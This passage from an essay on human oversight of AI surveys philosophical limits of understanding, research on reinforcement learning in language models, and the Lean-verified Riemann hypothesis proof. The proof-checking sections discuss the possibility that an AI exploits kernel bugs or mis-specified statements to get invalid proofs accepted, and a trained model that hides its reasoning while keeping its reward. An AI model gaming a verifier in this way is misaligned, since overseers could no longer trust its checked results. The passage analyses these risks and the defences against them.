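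He also uses the example of bats, which find their way by echoes. A complete theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences. He thinks understanding that theory would require knowing what those experiences are like, which a creature that has never had them can't know. The argument depends on that requirement, but for many practical purposes a person doesn't need to know what an experience is like. For example, a deaf engineer can design an excellent hearing aid.

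Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". People can understand part of the world by having a true theory of it, or understand a theory in the sense that it makes intuitive sense to them. McGinn's evidence is mostly about bewilderment, such as how strange it seems that grey matter should produce colours. Vlerick and Boudry reply that people may be able to find and use the right theory even if it never stops seeming strange. They suggest quantum mechanics as an example. Physicists use its equations to make accurate predictions, although most people find it counterintuitive that a particle could be in two places at once.

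An explanation can also be fairly easy to grasp but false, as Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy was. An overseer should be wary of an explanation that makes immediate sense, especially when it comes from the system whose plan needs approval. New cases, like the grandmasters' puzzles, are a better test of understanding. For example, someone who understood Thompson's circuit could have predicted the temperature at which it would start to flicker.

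Vlerick and Boudry show that a feeling of deep mystery is poor evidence that some things are beyond human understanding, though they acknowledge that this does not establish that the human mind can understand everything.

### What we might be unable to imagine

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, David Wolpert (2022), a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, considers ideas that we could not even wonder about. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, has no notion of a question, let alone the ability to answer one about physics. Wolpert asks whether we too lack tools of thought as basic as the question.

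He gives several reasons to think so. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given us little more intelligence than we needed on the African savanna. He also argues, on statistical grounds he admits are crude, that since every other species lacks the abilities needed to understand all of physical reality, we probably lack them too.

The statistical argument would also wrongly predict that humans have not produced written mathematics, because no other species has. The argument from evolution is stronger, but organs can often do things they were not selected for, as when hands play the piano.

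Wolpert points out that every mathematical proof and every theory in physics is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human language has the same form, and people developed it for purposes such as talking around a campfire. He finds it suspicious that reality should fit so neatly into this form. The fit may seem close only because we can't describe anything that falls outside that form.

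Wolpert acknowledges that his own essay is a finite string of symbols too. An AI on an ordinary digital computer also works with finite strings of symbols, which is a bigger difficulty in judging whether it could surpass us. If such strings leave out much of reality, they do so for the AI as well.

Thompson's experiment suggests a way around this. His program handled only strings of 1,800 bits and their scores. It contained no theory of silicon, yet it found a circuit that used physical effects missing from the designers' description. A search can find an option that works for reasons beyond human understanding, even if the machine can't represent those reasons either.

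At the end of his essay, Wolpert suggests that we could put his question to our successors, including future AI systems. But if an AI told us there were ideas we could never conceive, we would need some way to judge whether it was right, or even whether we had understood the answer.

### Can a way of thinking be untranslatable?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argues against the idea that other beings might think in concepts completely foreign to ours. In his view, two speakers share a set of concepts if we can translate one's language into the other's. A completely foreign set of concepts would therefore belong to a language we couldn't translate at all.

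But we would need some reason to call it a language. People say that a set of concepts organises experience or fits the facts. Davidson argues that "fitting the facts" just means being true, so the aliens' language would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He thinks we can't make sense of this, because we can't understand what it is for a sentence to be true without being able to say in our own words what it means.

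The idea also fails if only part of a language can be translated. To interpret a speaker, we have to assume that most of what they believe is true. If a friend with good eyesight points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, we usually conclude that they use the word differently from us, not that they can't see the boat. We can make sense of differences only when we agree on much else, and we don't have to treat any remaining difference as one of concepts rather than opinion.

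One of Davidson's examples applies to AI oversight. He imagines that we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian thought would then seem to be out of our reach, but Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we might wonder whether we had translated them correctly. People who use one AI system to explain a more advanced one have the same problem, and they can't solve it by adding more interpreters.

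Davidson's argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have identified thoughts that humans can never have, but a weaker reason to think that no such thoughts exist. He says in passing that he will "neglect possible asymmetries", but an option that only a machine can understand would involve an asymmetry. The machine might follow everything we say while we followed only part of what it said, much as adults understand small children better than children understand adults. His argument is also about speakers with beliefs, whereas Thompson's circuit works without having any beliefs to interpret.

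### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Davidson. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he holds that people can explain anything that can be explained, according to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He thinks an AI would be a universal explainer too, so its understanding would not differ in kind from ours.

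Deutsch said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he argued, people can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to think just as fast. If he is right, people can understand any option, though some may take a very long time to learn.

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* describes Deutsch's disagreement with the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch compares this view to belief in magic. The article argues that Rees is more scientific, because we evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But we do understand a good deal about black holes, so this argument is incomplete.

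Commenters on LessWrong raise better objections. One is that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. A truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, but people's memory is limited, which also limits the theories they can hold in mind. AI systems are finite too, but their limits may be much higher.

Another objection is that using a computer doesn't guarantee understanding. Deutsch likes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. A commenter answers that the pencil helped because Einstein took the important results back into his head and reasoned further with them. A person can work through a billion steps of someone else's program without understanding anything. The commenter accepts that if engineers slowly upgraded their brain, their future self might come to understand anything at all. But that future self still couldn't explain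 it to the present one, any more than an adult could explain the uses of group theory in semiconductor physics to a child in kindergarten.

Nobody has settled this dispute. McGinn and Wolpert give reasons to expect that humans have limits, but they can't produce a clear example. Deutsch's view is hard to test because it fits both the ideas people have understood and those they haven't understood yet. Options beyond all human understanding may exist, but nobody has confirmed one.

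### Understanding in time to decide

Deutsch's view implies that an overseer could be taught enough to judge any option in a finite time. McGinn's implies that for some options no amount of teaching would be enough. An overseer doesn't need to know which view is right, because oversight requires the teaching to finish before the decision is due. If the overseer has a week, a lesson that takes 300 years is no more useful than one that can never succeed.

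L varies widely. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's chess ideas from a few puzzles. Thompson's search took up to three weeks, but after about three years he and his colleague still didn't know how the circuit measured time. The same equipment could have produced around 50 more circuits in that time. If a system finds options faster than people can study them, the number its overseers haven't studied will grow every month, even if each option is understandable.

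What people can understand in principle still matters somewhat in practice. If L is only long, research and better teaching now may shorten it before an urgent decision arrives. If nobody could ever understand the option, that effort would be wasted and the overseer would need another kind of evidence. The overseer usually can't tell which is the case, so it makes sense to try teaching for a while and also keep looking for other evidence.

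Sometimes the overseer can also wait and study longer. Nobody would have been harmed if Thompson had spent ten years studying his tone detector before using it, but a doctor treating a patient with sepsis may have only an hour.

It is often more useful to seek a partial understanding of a circuit than a complete one. An engineer who wants to use the tone detector needs to know whether it will keep working, not where the hidden charge is. Some circuits behave well for a long time and then suddenly change, which tests of a few seconds would never reveal. Thompson and his colleague found that the tone detector returned to the same stable logic state every time the input went high. From this they concluded, without yet understanding the timing mechanism, that a fault was very unlikely to build up over time.

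In other cases people can check a result without understanding how anyone reached it, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians obtained with AI in November 2026. They can also focus on understanding a safeguard. An engineer could surround a strange circuit with a simple device that detects a wrong output and resets the circuit, and could even prove mathematically that the device works. The engineer would then need to understand only the device. But someone has to be able to recognise a wrong output, and the reset has to come before any serious harm. A circuit that sorts tones meets both conditions easily, but a drug dose may not, because the harm can look like the illness and a doctor can't always take the dose back.

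## Whether language models go beyond the human text they learned from

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, then usually train it further with RL, which rewards good answers whether or not a person would have written them. Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it already had.

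### Predicting what people write

A base model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page contains the line "1,073, 29, 37", a product followed by its two prime factors. The writer chose 29 and 37 and multiplied them. The model sees 1,073 first, so to predict 29 it has to factor the number, which is much harder than multiplying.

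The same is true of more ordinary text. Scientists write a results section after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the results without running it. People also make mistakes, and the model has to predict which ones. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows you so well that she can play you, errors included, without being as error-prone as you are.

He concludes that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human". Some commenters objected that humans can't achieve a perfect score on practically any task, including chess, and that this is little help in predicting how well a particular system will do. Others defended a narrower claim, that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human ability. This claim seems right, and it removes one reason to expect models to stop at the human level, but it doesn't show that they get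 past it.

Even a language model with more ability than the people who wrote its training text will usually write as they do. If it predicted text perfectly, its samples would contain the same mistakes as human text, just as often. It could still be useful in ways those writers were not, because a user can ask for things in a different order. For example, someone who types "1,073" and lets the model continue may get factors of that number that they didn't know.

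Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the records. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which makes the model choose its most likely move nearly every time. If players make different mistakes, the most common move avoids many of them. Low-temperature sampling makes the model consistent, like the imitator that always chose option B in the earlier example, but does not help it find option C.

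The training text also affects the model's output in less obvious ways. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the open base model Olmo-3-7B begin every answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. In a late part of its training text, 83% of the machine-written examples of step-by-step reasoning began with "Okay", so the word may have led the model to write the kind of text that usually followed it.

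To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that part of the text and retrained the model. When they made answers begin with "Chicken", this model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model retrained on the unedited text. On one problem, the second model followed "Chicken" with a different problem it had made up about chicken nuggets.

The machine-written examples also show that a base model no longer learns only from human text, and that some of its habits come from other models.

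### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that relying on human data limits what AI can achieve. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent standard, but think it probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. They argue that text that could still improve a strong model is running out, and that it doesn't contain theorems nobody has proved or technologies nobody has invented.

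Silver and Sutton also think the way developers use human judgement limits what models can learn. Many models learn from experts who rate an answer before anyone has tried it. If the expert doesn't recognize a good strategy, the model gets a low reward and learns to avoid it. Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure what happens after the action. For a cake recipe, that could mean asking people whether they liked the cake instead of asking an expert to judge the recipe.

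"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives as its main recent example AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more by trial and error, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper also argues that a system trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People got past such explanations by testing ideas against the world.

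The argument about raters is convincing, and move 37 illustrates it well because expert commentators would have rated it poorly. AlphaProof is a more limited example, because a computer can check a proof exactly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems did well in simulations with precise rewards but not on open-ended problems in the real world. They suggest that a health assistant could learn from measurements such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep. The sepsis studies show how hard it can be to learn from outcomes, even one as clear as survival.

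Their case shows that RL can go beyond human data when it has a good reward and enough exploration. Researchers have run experiments to find out whether the RL that developers have applied to language models has also done so.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Most of these experiments use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

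pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is about 92%. A single attempt would usually miss this ability, so researchers use pass@k with a large k to test what a base model could already do before RL.

Suppose a test has two problems, and RL makes the model very good at one while it loses the ability to solve the other.

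| | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | almost 100% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The RL model is nine times better for anyone who wants one answer, but it can solve only half as many problems.

The measure can overstate the ability of a model that guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. If k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large, even random typing would produce a correct proof.

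### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The starting models for mathematics were base models, and those for programming and pictures had already had some further training. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts.

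In another experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Adding a KL penalty, which discourages a model from diverging from its base model, made little difference to pass@1 and lowered pass@128. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but often reduced the number of problems they could solve.

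Guessing explains little of this result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues go further and say that the RL models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Part of their evidence is that a base model was as likely to produce the RL model's answers as its own more typical ones. But this comparison used only two problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model, so it can't support a claim about RL in general.

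### Why RL can get stuck, and how it can get further

A common RL algorithm called GRPO helps explain the limit. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a checker gives each a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm scores each answer as

A = (r − average r in the group) / standard deviation of r in the group,

and makes answers with positive scores more likely. If two of eight answers are right, those two score about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. A problem that it solves once in 1,000 attempts would produce a right answer in fewer than 1% of these groups.

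AlphaGo didn't have this difficulty when it played itself, because one side won every game.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined RL with a teacher's worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and then used RL. Across five models, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points above the base models. Some of that improvement presumably came from the teacher, so the result isn't clear evidence that RL can make discoveries on its own.

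Another possibility is to train for longer. ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), ProRL argues that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model couldn't, even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL's gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. The same paper reports that RL in stages enabled a model to solve every problem in a new, artificial family. RL may therefore add little in competition mathematics, which base models have already learned a lot about, and much more on unfamiliar puzzles.

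*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* provides the clearest evidence for new procedures. Abdulsalam and colleagues invented a small language with rules for replacing strings of letters, so they knew everything in the base model's training text and could check every step the model wrote. One rule turns "ae" into "c", and another turns "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and it got a reward only if that letter was correct.

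Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would take more space than the model had, so it needed shortcuts that were not in its training text, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, then combined them into valid shortcuts, which it reused.

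The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to work through step by step, with 16 attempts at each. The starting model rarely solved them in 1,024 attempts. One shortcut the trained model used was simplifying "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to "X", which training had never shown or required.

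These results are less dramatic than they sound because space was limited. The base model could already do the individual steps and might have solved more of the hard problems with more space. Even so, the shortcuts were new procedures for the model, and Yue and colleagues' conclusion can't be true of RL in general.

### Borrowing the RL model's words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which words account for the difference in a model's performance before and after reinforcement learning (RL). Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.00% of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 on a single attempt, and the same model solved 19.32% after RL.

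They then built a hybrid of the two models. At each position, both models processed the text so far. If their most likely next tokens differed, the hybrid used the RL model's. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. The hybrid used the RL model's token at about 4% of positions and scored 18.44%, which recovers (18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00), or 90.5%, of the gain.

The RL model's most common opening was "Alright". Making the base model start with that word, with no other help, raised its score to 13.23%, recovering 35% of the RL model's gain. Borrowing from the RL model later in the response added another 5.2 points. On MATH-500, Wang and colleagues recovered almost the whole gain with two opening tokens, so the opening's share of the gain seems to depend on the problems and the models. AIME problems are harder and may need more good decisions after the opening.

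The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% it borrowed came to about 250 tokens per answer. That is a lot for what the paper's subtitle calls "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". Each borrowed token also affected what the base model wrote next, and the answers became nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

Simple imitations of the RL model failed. The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, often before checking its work, while the base model wrote it 0.3 times. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its score fell to 4.48%. They also tried a sampling method that favours whole answers that are already likely under the base model, but it brought no consistent gain on AIME. RL had therefore changed which token the model was most likely to write at particular points, beyond making likely answers likelier,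 and many of these tokens were ordinary words.

With 256 attempts at each problem, the RL models no longer did better than the base models, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the hybrids did better than both.

| | Base model | RL model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1 attempt | 10.26% | 19.77% | 18.98% |
| Qwen3-4B, 256 attempts | 61.64% | 61.40% | 67.50% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1 attempt | 19.77% | 28.32% | 27.16% |
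| Qwen3-8B, 256 attempts | 68.33% | 66.82% | 72.50% |

(These figures come from a separate run, so the single-attempt scores for Qwen3-4B differ slightly from those above.)

For Qwen3-4B, the hybrid's lead over the RL model is unlikely to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its lead over the base model is less certain, with an interval of −0.3 to 10.7 points. The hybrid also runs two models for every token, so 256 attempts take more compute than they would with either model alone. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that an RL model's own pass@256 can understate the value of what it learned, because some of its choices help more when the base model's variety is preserved. They don't claim that RL created solutions the base model could never reach.

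### Twenty-nine newly solved problems

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. They found 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly after it. When the base model attempted each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. On average, 23.5% of its attempts were correct, so most of these problems were never far beyond its ability.

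Much of the models' apparent improvement in mathematics early in training was better formatting. The model received the reward only if it put its answer between particular markers. During a short reinforcement learning run, the share of answers that were correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. The base model had often solved the problem but formatted the answer in a way the checker didn't accept.

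Longer training gave a different result. After Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model, which they describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They measured this on a different model from the one with the 29 problems, so it is unclear whether the base model could have matched the later gains if given 64 attempts.

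These experiments don't justify the general conclusion that RL only brings out what a base model can already do. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and many of the training runs were short. The results therefore shouldn't be used to predict the limits of the leading systems.

The mathematics tests also contain only school and competition problems, whose writers already knew the answers. A model could double its score on them without discovering anything people didn't already know.

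### Unlikely for a model, unconsidered by people

Even if RL only made a base model's rare answers more common, those answers could still be new to people. A language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to every possible string of tokens, including proofs and plans that nobody has thought of. An answer was "already in the base model" if the model would produce it given enough samples, whether or not any person had ever considered it.

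For example, AlphaGo's imitative network assigned Move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, which gives it roughly a 10% chance of playing the move at least once in 1,024 attempts. By the standard of these experiments, pure imitation could almost have produced the move, although professional players had dismissed it.

A base model can also combine ideas that no single author has combined. Suppose one paper describes a chemical, another describes a disease, and nobody has read both. A model trained on both papers might suggest a link between the chemical and the disease once in 500 attempts. RL with a suitable reward could make that its usual answer, and its users would see an idea they hadn't thought of.

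An option can also be new to a model without being new to people. The rule for simplifying "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" was new to Qwen3-4B, but any logic student could work it out. Pass@k helps determine whether an option is new to a model, but not whether it is new to people.

For an overseer, how often a model gives an answer may matter more than where the idea came from. An answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts is easy to miss in testing and unlikely to affect anyone, but after RL the model may give it every day. The overseer also needs a way to recognise a good answer. Pass@k counts a success if any of k attempts passes a check, but someone with 256 business plans and no reliable check can't tell which one is good.

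### Following the written reasoning

If a model finds an unfamiliar answer, its written reasoning might help people judge that answer. But the rewards in these experiments depend mostly on the final answer, so they don't directly encourage the model to keep its reasoning easy to follow. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and they expect systems that learn from experience to find more efficient ones, which would make their reasoning harder to read.

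The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect and mixed. Du and colleagues found that RL suppressed some patterns inside their models associated with malformed characters, stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and endless blank lines. This should make answers easier to read. In a model that had already learned to follow instructions, RL instead suppressed wordy connecting phrases, which might make its reasoning either crisper or harder to follow.

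One heavily trained model almost stopped showing its reasoning on the training problems. Its answers to them shrank from 205 tokens to 9, little more than the final number, while its reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length for problems from other sets.

The shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment also omit steps, so a reader who sees "bae" become "a" has to work out what is missing. The researchers could check thousands of these shortcuts only because they had written the rules. But RL produced far fewer invalid steps than a simpler method that trained the model on its own successful answers, including any bad steps in them. In that experiment, the reasoning became both more compressed and more reliable. In Yue and colleagues' GSM8K check, readers found sound reasoning about as often after RL as before.

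None of these studies measured how easily people could follow the reasoning. Even reasoning that reads well may not show what helped the model reach its answer. "Okay" and "Alright" each raised a model's accuracy considerably, though a reader would take them for pleasantries. After Wang and colleagues edited the training text, "Chicken" raised accuracy considerably too. These words worked because of the text that had followed them in training, which a reader can't learn from their meaning.

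## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: correct, checked and not yet understood

A language model's written reasoning may not show what led it to an answer. This matters less in mathematics, where a proof is valid if each step follows from earlier ones, however its author found it. If a proof is written in a precise enough language, a computer can check every step, which is called formal verification.

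On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was the best-known open problem in mathematics. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, but no readable paper. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

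Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks 17 million lines is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. In his note, Alpöge gives that figure for a written-out version that he produced to amuse himself and did not post because he considered it unreadable.

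### Counting the primes

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number t, roughly one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions as far as x gives li(x), an estimate of the number of primes up to x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498.

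Bernhard Riemann connected such errors to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and so marks a point on a plane. The sum approaches a fixed value only if the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other point except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. Riemann hypothesized that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line.

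Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimate, and the further right the zero is, the faster its wave grows as x increases. If they all lie on the line, the error can't grow much faster than the square root of x. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the count of primes up to x differs from li(x) by less than

√x × ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards. At a million, this allows an error of about 550.

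Schoenfeld's result was one of many that depended on the hypothesis. Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The proof made all of these results theorems.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Lean organisations endorsed the proof of Riemann's original conjecture, and Alpöge's code also proves a more general version. This version extends the conjecture to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of similar functions that help to count the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

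### How a proof checker works

Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but there are usually too many steps.

Even 2 + 2 = 4 takes several. Lean builds the whole numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly taking the next number. Addition has two rules: n + 0 = n, and n + next(m) = next(n + m). Therefore

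2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4.

A small program called the kernel checks that every equals sign follows from a rule or a definition. Similarly, given a proof that A implies B and a proof of A, it accepts B only if the two As match exactly. Longer proofs are made of many such steps.

People have to trust only the kernel. A proof can come from a mathematician, a language model or a random search, and the kernel rejects it if any step doesn't follow. People can therefore find out whether an argument is valid without knowing how Claude found it or whether Claude was reliable.

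Readers do need to know what the proof assumes. Lean has three standard axioms, which it accepts without proof. Anthropic reports that its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, relies on only these three. But an author can add another axiom, such as the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the kernel will then accept a one-line proof of the hypothesis. This trick is easy to catch, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Terence Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, calls added axioms a cheat that readers must rule out. He is helping to run a public registry of Lean proofs to make such checks easier for people who don't know Lean.

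### Who checks the checker?

The kernel could also have a bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and found several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless told to.

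The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people. If three checkers each had a 1% chance of accepting a given invalid proof, and their bugs were unrelated, all three would accept it one time in a million. This wouldn't help against a flaw in Lean's logic, because all the checkers would share it.

Breitner wanted a checker that could rule out both problems. His first attempt treated every Lean expression as a name for a set in ordinary set theory. Whenever the checker simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove that both named the same set. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow. He then created con-leche, which comes with a general proof that, if set theory is consistent, it can never accept a false statement.

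The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code for the Riemann proof and got the same export. Lean's kernel, con-leche, a second verified checker and several independent ones all accepted the exported proof. The checkers worked from the export because it couldn't run any malicious code hidden in the original.

Everyone involved could still have made the same mistake, but this is much less likely than an error in a long paper that a few referees have read. When the company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, it found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026).

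### The statement still needs a reader

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line version in Lean looks right but allows a, b and c to be 0. His version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

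Nobody could prove that version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone mistakenly defined the zeta function as one that is never zero. The statement "every zero lies on the line" would then be true because there would be no zeros, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. An AI system that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof would have a strong incentive to find such a mistake.

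The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and was already in Mathlib. It requires every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 to have real part 1/2, except −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean must assign it a value. Experts had examined this statement carefully before Alpöge's proof existed. The Lean organisations then used two separate tools to confirm that his code proves exactly that statement.

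The general version needs more care, because Alpöge's release supplies its own wording. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the wording clause by clause. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Some of the functions have zeros with a real part of exactly 0, so replacing "greater than" with "at least" would make the statements false. Another AI system could compare the wording with a textbook, but this would produce a judgement rather than a proof.

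Some statements are far longer. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand Axiom Math's version of the classification, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This makes sense because the theorem gives a complete list of certain mathematical objects, and a mistake in defining one of them would probably make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable.

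Readers who see only that a paper comes with checked Lean code may also easily assume that the code covers more than it does. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

### Old ideas in a very long chain

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge describes some of the proof's ideas. The argument developed from Sergei Stepanov's work on function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. Mathematicians proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields in the twentieth century.

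Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. For example, (x − 1)³ has degree 3, and its zero at 1 counts three times. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 12 and each solution counts three times, there can be at most four solutions.

Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of a repeated zero, and the lifts are applied in a chain. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which Alpöge expects to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For the primes up to a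 million, the chain would have 1,000 lifts.

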